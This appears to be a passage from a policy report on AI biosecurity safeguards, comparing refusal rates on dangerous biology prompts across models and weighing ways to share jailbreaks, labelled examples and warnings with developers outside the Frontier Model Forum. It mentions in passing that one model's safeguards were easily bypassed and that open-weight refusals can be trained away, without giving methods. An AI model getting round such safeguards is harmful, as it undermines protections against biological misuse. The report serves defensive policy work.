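| Grok 4.20 | No | No | 80.2% in May, 68.0% in July |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | No | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July |
| gpt-oss 120B | Yes | Yes | 47.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | No | Yes | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 models | Yes | No | About 9% to 12% |
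| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | Yes | 5.6% |

Forum membership predicts these results poorly. Google joined the Forum in 2023, but its later Gemini 2.5 models refused about as rarely as Mistral's (9.1% to 10.2%). xAI's Grok did better in May than Google's and OpenAI's newest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 28 points within weeks, apparently because Google started blocking requests before the model answered them, a step Google could have taken earlier.

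Open-weight models are a better guide, since none in this study refused even half of the dangerous prompts. They differ from hosted models partly because separate filters protect only the hosted ones. Marshall and colleagues did not try jailbreaks or measure whether the answers were accurate or useful.

Reflection AI's later comparison of 13 open-weight models offers some support for the opposite view. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of requests and OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B refused 61.3%, while ten models from outside developers refused 35.9% or less. gpt-oss scored higher than in the earlier study, probably because Reflection AI used a different procedure. But Beam, also from an outside developer, refused 64.6%, more than gpt-oss, so a developer can reach that level without joining the Forum. Meta and OpenAI also have more money and larger safety teams than most outsiders.

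Moonshot's models suggest that refusals can improve quickly too. Kimi K2.6 refused less than 30% of the dangerous prompts in the BioTIER study. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the newer model answered only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, although its safeguards were easy to bypass.

Priorities seem to best explain why well-funded developers omit biological safeguards. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data but postponed filters for individual harms until future models, although *Deep Ignorance* had published a filtering method over a year earlier. The estimated $250,000 cost of filtering would not have been a serious obstacle, since one stage of Beam's training used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which would cost roughly $14 million even at $2 per chip-hour. The company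 may have worried about losing useful biology knowledge or delaying the launch.

Other developers say less about their reasons. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released capable open-weight models without presenting evaluations comparable to a rival's. The companies may have run tests privately. They may also believe that models should answer questions already answered in the scientific literature, in which case a low refusal score reflects a policy that more information would not change.

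A lack of money is a better explanation for a developer with 120 employees. The virology test and the filtering code are free, but the company needs people who can interpret the results, and it may have to choose between hiring a biologist and hiring another engineer. It can manage a basic filter and refusal training, but large human trials and repeated outside red-teaming would be difficult.

Missing information explains some narrower failures. Marshall and colleagues found one dangerous topic on which most models answered every prompt. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious Claude models failed to refuse. The study gives the topic only a code name for safety reasons, but a developer with access to the benchmark can identify it. In this case, the Forum's members had missed the same topic as other developers, and an independent evaluator found it.

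### What is available at each step

| Step | Public | On request or for a fee | Apparently only in closed channels | Cost of the gap if hosted | Cost of the gap if downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Forum briefs, framework for bacterial threats | Specialist consultants | Detailed threat models, intelligence | Moderate: some tests aim at the wrong skills | Moderate, with no chance to correct mistakes after release |
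| Evaluation | WMDP-Bio | Virology Capabilities Test, other SecureBio tests, outside assessments | Large laboratories' own tests, tests using classified knowledge | Small, except near the frontier | Small, but potentially serious near the frontier |
| Data filtering | *Deep Ignorance* code and models, later research | Papers used to build filters | Detailed topic lists and datasets | Small, because other safeguards can compensate | Potentially large |
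| Refusals | BioTIER classification, Reflection AI's method | BioTIER prompts | Forum resources on biology prompts, jailbreak collections | Moderate | Small, because users can remove refusals |
| Classifiers and monitoring | gpt-oss-safeguard | Red-teamers | Labelled examples, private warnings | Large | Almost none |
| Release decision | Other developers' decisions, proposals for staged release | Outside testers' findings | Early warnings about capabilities | Small, because the developer can withdraw the model | Potentially large |

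## Ways to widen access, and how other industries have done it

Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum mostly lack private warnings, labelled examples and early news of what the strongest models can do. DNA manufacturers, social media companies, banks and local governments all share similar material through groups that admit far smaller organisations than the Forum does.

| Body | Who can join | Fees | What members share | What small organisations receive | What went wrong |
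|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) | DNA manufacturers that show they can screen orders | No widely published figure | Database of dangerous sequences, screening rules | The database if they join, free tools from other organisations if they don't | No retesting after entry, and about a fifth of the industry stayed outside |
| Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) | Online platforms that ban terrorist content and can act on reports of it | Founders paid most of the early costs | Digital fingerprints of known content | The same fingerprints, and coaching before they join | Outsiders can't check the database, and rivals reportedly kept out TikTok |
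| Financial services center (FS-ISAC) | Financial firms | Rise with the firm's size | Warnings about attackers and their methods | The main alerts at a low price | Attackers took over a staff email account |
| State and local government center (MS-ISAC) | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Free until 2025, paid since | Warnings, monitoring of networks | Formerly the full basic service at no cost | Mass departures when federal money ended |

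### DNA manufacturers

A laboratory that needs a gene can email its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. A few sequences come from dangerous organisms, so responsible companies check each order and each customer. Five large manufacturers formed the IGSC in 2009 to standardize these checks. IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes the protocol. Members compare the complete sequence of every gene ordered with public databases and with a Regulated Pathogen Database that the consortium built.

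*Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the US engineering biology non-profit EBRC, reports that before joining, a company has to show it can screen orders. This is a better kind of entry rule than the Forum's 12-month definition because it tests whether an applicant can use the shared information properly.

However, the consortium did not require members to repeat the test, and membership turned out to be weak evidence of good screening. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that they had sent 38 manufacturers orders that should have been refused, and that 36 had filled them.

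Companies outside the consortium were the other problem. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* reports that members account for roughly 80% of the industry and that the consortium actively recruits. A malicious customer needs only one careless supplier, so the members' safety depended on the companies that hadn't joined. AI developers are in the same position when one model refuses a request that another will answer.

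Two non-profits have since made it possible for manufacturers to screen orders without joining an organisation. IBBIS, based in Geneva and set up in 2024, offers a free, open-source screening tool that a small manufacturer can run on its own computers. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs a free service that encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences it is checked against. The manufacturer learns whether the order has a match but never sees the full list, and SecureDNA never sees the order.

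EBRC (2025) told the US government in November that IBBIS, SecureDNA and MITRE, a research non-profit, were working towards using NIST test data to assess manufacturers' screening. EBRC also warned that companies interpret the term "sequence of concern" differently. AI developers that write their own rules for biology questions have the same problem, and a shared set of labelled examples would reduce it.

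The comparison with DNA screening has limits. Software can match a DNA order against a list, but people can word a question to a chatbot in too many ways for a list of forbidden questions to catch much. Giving away a tool that recognises dangerous sequences is also fairly safe because most of them are already in public databases, whereas a working jailbreak is dangerous in itself.

### Fingerprints of terrorist content

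Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017. When a member removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, to a shared database. Other members compute hashes of what their users upload and check them against the database. Each company decides for itself whether to remove a matching video.

A small platform can therefore recognise thousands of videos that its staff have never seen, without storing any of them. If the database leaked, nobody could turn the hashes back into videos, but a propagandist might use the hashes to check which copies members would catch.

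GIFCT has no requirement about size or technical leadership. Applicants must ban terrorist content, be able to receive and act on reports, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, coaches small platforms that don't yet qualify. The Frontier Model Forum has no equivalent program, and a few months of coaching might help a 20-person AI company more than a lower fee would.

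Civil liberties groups have complained for years that outsiders can't inspect the database. Mistakes matter more in a shared system because every participant can repeat them. In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, described a mistake that involved only Meta's internal database. A reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police, and software then removed it wherever users posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. If Forum members shared a dataset that labelled ordinary virology as dangerous, models from many companies would refuse the same legitimate scientists.

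GIFCT also shows the risk of letting competitors judge applicants. WIRED reported in 2024 that companies on its board had blocked TikTok from joining. They may have had good reasons, since some people feared that TikTok's Chinese owner would see the shared material. But TikTok was also taking users and advertising from several of them, and the public could not tell which concern led to the decision. An application to the Forum from a Chinese AI developer would raise the same security and competition concerns.

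### Banks and local governments

Operators of essential services exchange warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999. Its fees rise with firm size, and historically the smallest banks paid a few hundred dollars a year while the largest paid tens of thousands. Small banks got the main alerts, and the higher fees bought extra services.

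Members of such centers mark each warning with a colour that shows who may see it. Red is only for the people who receive it directly, amber is for their organisation and sometimes its clients, green is for the wider community, and clear is for anyone. The sender chooses the colour, so a bank can share something sensitive with a few people without keeping ordinary warnings from everyone else. The Forum's three reporting tiers for biological evaluations work similarly, but the Forum has not defined who belongs to the middle group.

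In 2018 an FS-ISAC employee fell for a phishing email, and the attacker used the employee's account to send malicious messages to members, who were inclined to trust anything from that address. Any hub for AI warnings would be a tempting target for the same reason, however carefully it chose its members.

MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments, shows how much access depends on funding. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it. Federal funding kept basic membership free until September 2025, when the funding ended and MS-ISAC started charging. By June 2026 it had lost dozens of states and more than 10,000 local jurisdictions, according to AI Shield Daily (2026), a blog that summarised reporting by Cybersecurity Dive. Many of those were presumably small places with one or two IT staff, which could least easily replace the service. The non-profit has since started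 a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments defend themselves, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), but the pilot is only a modest substitute for the free national service.

A cheap or free tier for small AI developers would need funding that is likely to last. The Forum's members could provide it more reliably than an annual government budget could, as long as they were willing.

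### How much each extra recipient adds to the risk

The main objection to wider access is the risk of leaks. The table extends the earlier hypothetical example, in which each company has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret in a year. The chance of at least one leak among *n* holders is then:

1 − 0.99^*n*

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 6 recipients for a year | 6% |
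| 60 recipients for a year | 45% |
| 60 recipients, but the secret matters for only three months | 14% |
| 6 recipients and one intermediary that tests other developers' models | 7% |
| 6 recipients at 1% and 54 less careful ones at 3% | 82% |

Giving everything to sixty companies looks reckless on these figures, especially if the newcomers have weaker security. But the table also shows that developers could fix the flaw quickly, so that the secret goes out of date, or let outsiders benefit from the secret without holding it. Either approach would help many developers while keeping the risk far below 45%.

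Adding a seventh recipient raises the chance of a leak by a little under one percentage point, so it is worth doing if the harm it prevents is more than about 1% of the harm a leak would cause. For a set of harmless labelled questions about yeast and lab equipment, almost any benefit would justify adding a recipient. Leaked details that would help someone make a weapon could do so much harm that even one more recipient is too many. A jailbreak falls somewhere in between, depending on how many models share the weakness and how soon their owners can fix it.

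The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all the recipients use one shared system, as FS-ISAC's members did, a single break-in can expose everything, whether there are six recipients or sixty. A larger group could be safer if the organisers used the extra fees to improve security, but that can't be relied on.

### Six options for AI

| Option | Who gains most | Who pays | Effect on leaks | Effect on antitrust exposure |
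|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership on easier terms | Outsiders near the frontier | Existing members, by accepting lower fees from newcomers | Largest increase, since newcomers see everything | Fewer complaints about exclusion, but more rivals in the room |
| Associate tier | Hosted services, developers about to release weights | Associates a little, members the rest | Moderate increase | Mixed, since members still choose who gets what |
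| Vetted intermediary | Any developer that passes published checks | Members, philanthropists or a government | Moderate increase, with one obvious target | Lower, since competitors no longer judge applicants |
| Evaluations with hidden questions | Small developers, and open-weight developers before release | The developer, or whoever subsidises the test | Very small increase | Very low |
| Timed release after a fix | Nearly everyone, after a delay | The company that writes up the flaw | Limited, because the secret loses its value | Low, since all developers get the same information |
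| Government-run center | Developers with little money | Taxpayers | Depends on the agency's security | Low if Congress grants protection, otherwise uncertain |

#### Easier membership, or an associate tier

The simplest reform would be to base fees on revenue and judge applicants by how dangerous their models are. If members now pay about $500,000 each, which is only a guess, twenty newcomers paying $25,000 each would together pay as much as one existing member. The Forum could afford to lose that much, so money isn't a convincing reason to keep small companies out.

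Staff time is a bigger problem. A company with one safety engineer can't attend bi-monthly workshops, read every warning and contribute its own findings. It would probably use only a few warnings a year, while its access would make all of them more likely to leak.

Associates could instead receive only what they are likely to use, namely warnings about flaws common to many models and the datasets on biology questions. They would pay less and have no vote. In return, they would have to report serious weaknesses they found themselves. The Forum's planned pilot with non-members could become an associate tier if the Forum extended it beyond other frontier companies.

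With an associate tier, members would still decide what counts as common to many models, and they could keep their most useful findings to themselves. This weakness would be hard to remove, but publishing a yearly count of the warnings sent to members, and of how many also went to associates, would make it visible.

#### A vetted intermediary

A neutral organisation could hold the sensitive material and decide who gets it under published rules. Microsoft, a Forum member, has already tried this in biology. In October 2025 its researchers reported in *Science* that they had found a weakness in the screening software DNA manufacturers use and had worked with manufacturers on a fix before publishing. They gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, which checks who is asking and why before releasing anything. Microsoft also gave IBBIS money to continue this work.

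The same approach would suit jailbreak collections and labelled biology questions. SecureBio is an obvious candidate to manage access, since it already vets people who ask for its virology test. But frontier laboratories pay SecureBio, so it would need to show that they had no say over which of their competitors got access.

An intermediary with five specialists at an assumed $200,000 each would cost about $1 million a year, a third of the Forum's operating revenue in 2025. The members could afford this, but the outsiders probably could not. If the members pay, they should commit the money for several years, because an intermediary that has to request funding every year will be reluctant to admit a company its funders dislike.

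This option does the most to reduce the antitrust problem of competitors judging applicants. Some antitrust risk remains because companies can also coordinate through an intermediary, so the intermediary would have to remove commercial details.

#### Evaluations with hidden questions

A developer can learn from a confidential test without seeing it. It could give an evaluator access to its model, and the evaluator could run the questions and send back a score with a rough description of the failures. Suppose the model should have refused 300 questions and answered 40 of them. If the evaluator adds that 31 of the 40 concern one area of laboratory work, the developer knows where to add training examples. SecureDNA protects its list of dangerous sequences in much the same way.

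Open-weight developers are well placed to use this because they have little to lose by giving an evaluator an early copy of weights they are about to publish. The evaluator could also test a version retrained to drop its refusals, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

A developer that can run a hidden test a hundred times can tune its model to the score without making it much safer, so the evaluator would have to limit the number of attempts or change the questions. The developer also learns less about why its safeguards failed than a Forum member would from a full description. For most small companies that loss is acceptable, because hidden tests don't require a vote by competitors and they leave the dangerous material where it already is.

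Classifiers could work in a similar way. A company hosting a model could send suspicious conversations to a filter run by someone else and get back only a warning or an all-clear. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA might be suitable, if the agency agreed. Users' privacy would be a serious obstacle.

#### Timed release

Under a long-standing routine in the software industry, the finder of a flaw tells the owner privately, gives the owner a fixed time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes. AI developers could adapt this routine for flaws in their safeguards. For example, the owner of the affected model might be told on the first day, other developers with a safety contact on day 30, and the public on day 120, with the dangerous details removed.

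This would cost very little and need no new organisation. It would also give other developers a reason to act quickly, because they would know when the news was coming out. Companies already publish some failures voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI started a scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, and it publishes examples without requiring proof of harm, according to THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026).

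A fix can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a working method of bypassing their safeguards should stay private for longer, perhaps permanently. A developer still working on its next open-weight model could safely receive a general warning, such as the kind of question that models fail to refuse. Forum members could start sending such warnings now if their agreement lets them pass findings on.

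#### A government-run center

A government could admit developers without asking their competitors, and it could pass on some of its own intelligence. But MS-ISAC's experience shows the risk of relying on federal money, and CAISI is already short of staff.

Legal protection would also need attention. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability and antitrust claims when they exchange cyber threat information. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) recommends that companies start with these protections when considering a new sharing scheme. But the Act is due to lapse on 11 December 2026 (Mercer, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). It was also written for computer security, so a jailbreak might count as a cyber threat but the results of a biology test probably would not.

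The Department of Homeland Security has also revived a council for discussing threats with industry, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new version lacks the old one's liability protections. Small companies are more likely to keep quiet than large ones, which can pay lawyers to work out what they may safely disclose, so clear liability protection for sharing biological safety information would help small companies most.

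### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a new industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come mainly from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which reported a target launch date of the end of the year or early 2027. The companies had apparently not announced a launch, a chief executive or membership rules by early December.

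The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

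Without that oversight, the comparison with FINRA is weak where it matters most to outsiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, which are public. A brokerage that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal to the Commission, but a start-up that disagreed with the new authority would have no comparable way to appeal unless the founders created one.

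According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's report, the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The planners had not decided who could join, or whether the authority would test models itself alongside CAISI. Some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry that would leave open-source developers with little say in the standards.

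Whether outsiders would get usable information depends mostly on what the authority publishes. Public standards for biological testing would help a small developer decide what to test, and a public list of certified auditors would help it choose whom to hire. The standards might also settle what counts as best practice under the EU's Code, which outsiders currently have to guess. Nothing reported so far suggests that the authority would pass on jailbreaks, labelled examples or early warnings, so those would still come through the Forum's channel.

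The authority could also make things worse because, as with the White House framework, customers might come to prefer approved models even if others were just as safe. The founders could avoid much of this by publishing every standard for free, letting any developer apply for an evaluation and giving outsiders some seats on the committees that write the rules. These measures would be fairly easy to promise before the launch but much harder to add afterwards.

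### The proposed AI information sharing center

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. The center would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

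The center did not exist by February 2026. Nick Andersen of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, described it then as "a pre-decisional memo" and gave no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). It seems not to have launched since. President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed standards for reporting incidents, but announced no new requirement. CISA was not on the task force (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026), which probably made progress harder.

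Andersen also said that the government didn't want to duplicate what private companies already had. That is sensible if existing groups are open to everyone who needs them. But if officials think the Forum's channel already covers AI developers, they may leave out the one function that developers outside the Forum lack.

IT-ISAC, an existing center for technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that no new center is needed. It notes that its members already discuss AI-related threats and that nothing prevents the government from sharing its intelligence today. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is persuasive for attacks in which hackers use AI as one tool among many. The argument is much less persuasive for flaws in the models' own safeguards, which few banks or water companies could do anything about.

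As described, the AI-ISAC would do little to help a developer build biological safeguards, because it concerns cybersecurity and mainly serves operators of essential services. An outside developer might learn that someone was trying to steal its weights, which is worth knowing before release, but not that its biology filter had a common weakness. The administration could change this by admitting any developer with a safety contact and giving CAISI a biology section to run. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) already commits the government to creating a supportive environment for open models.

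The government can move quickly on such projects. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover, and it was running about six weeks later under the name Gold Eagle. According to the White House (2026), it collects reports of flaws and passes prioritised fixes to government and industry. It also includes developers of open-source AI models, but officials wouldn't name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). At the end of July the administration had not explained how companies could take part or what confidentiality they could expect, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

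Gold Eagle doesn't handle biological information, and copying it would not be simple. Many companies run the same software and can install the same fix, but each AI developer has to retrain its own model or filter. A biological version would therefore have to send out test questions and advice instead of patches, and would need biologists to check them. It could start small, with CAISI receiving reports of weaknesses from any developer and privately warning other developers whose models were likely to have the same weaknesses.
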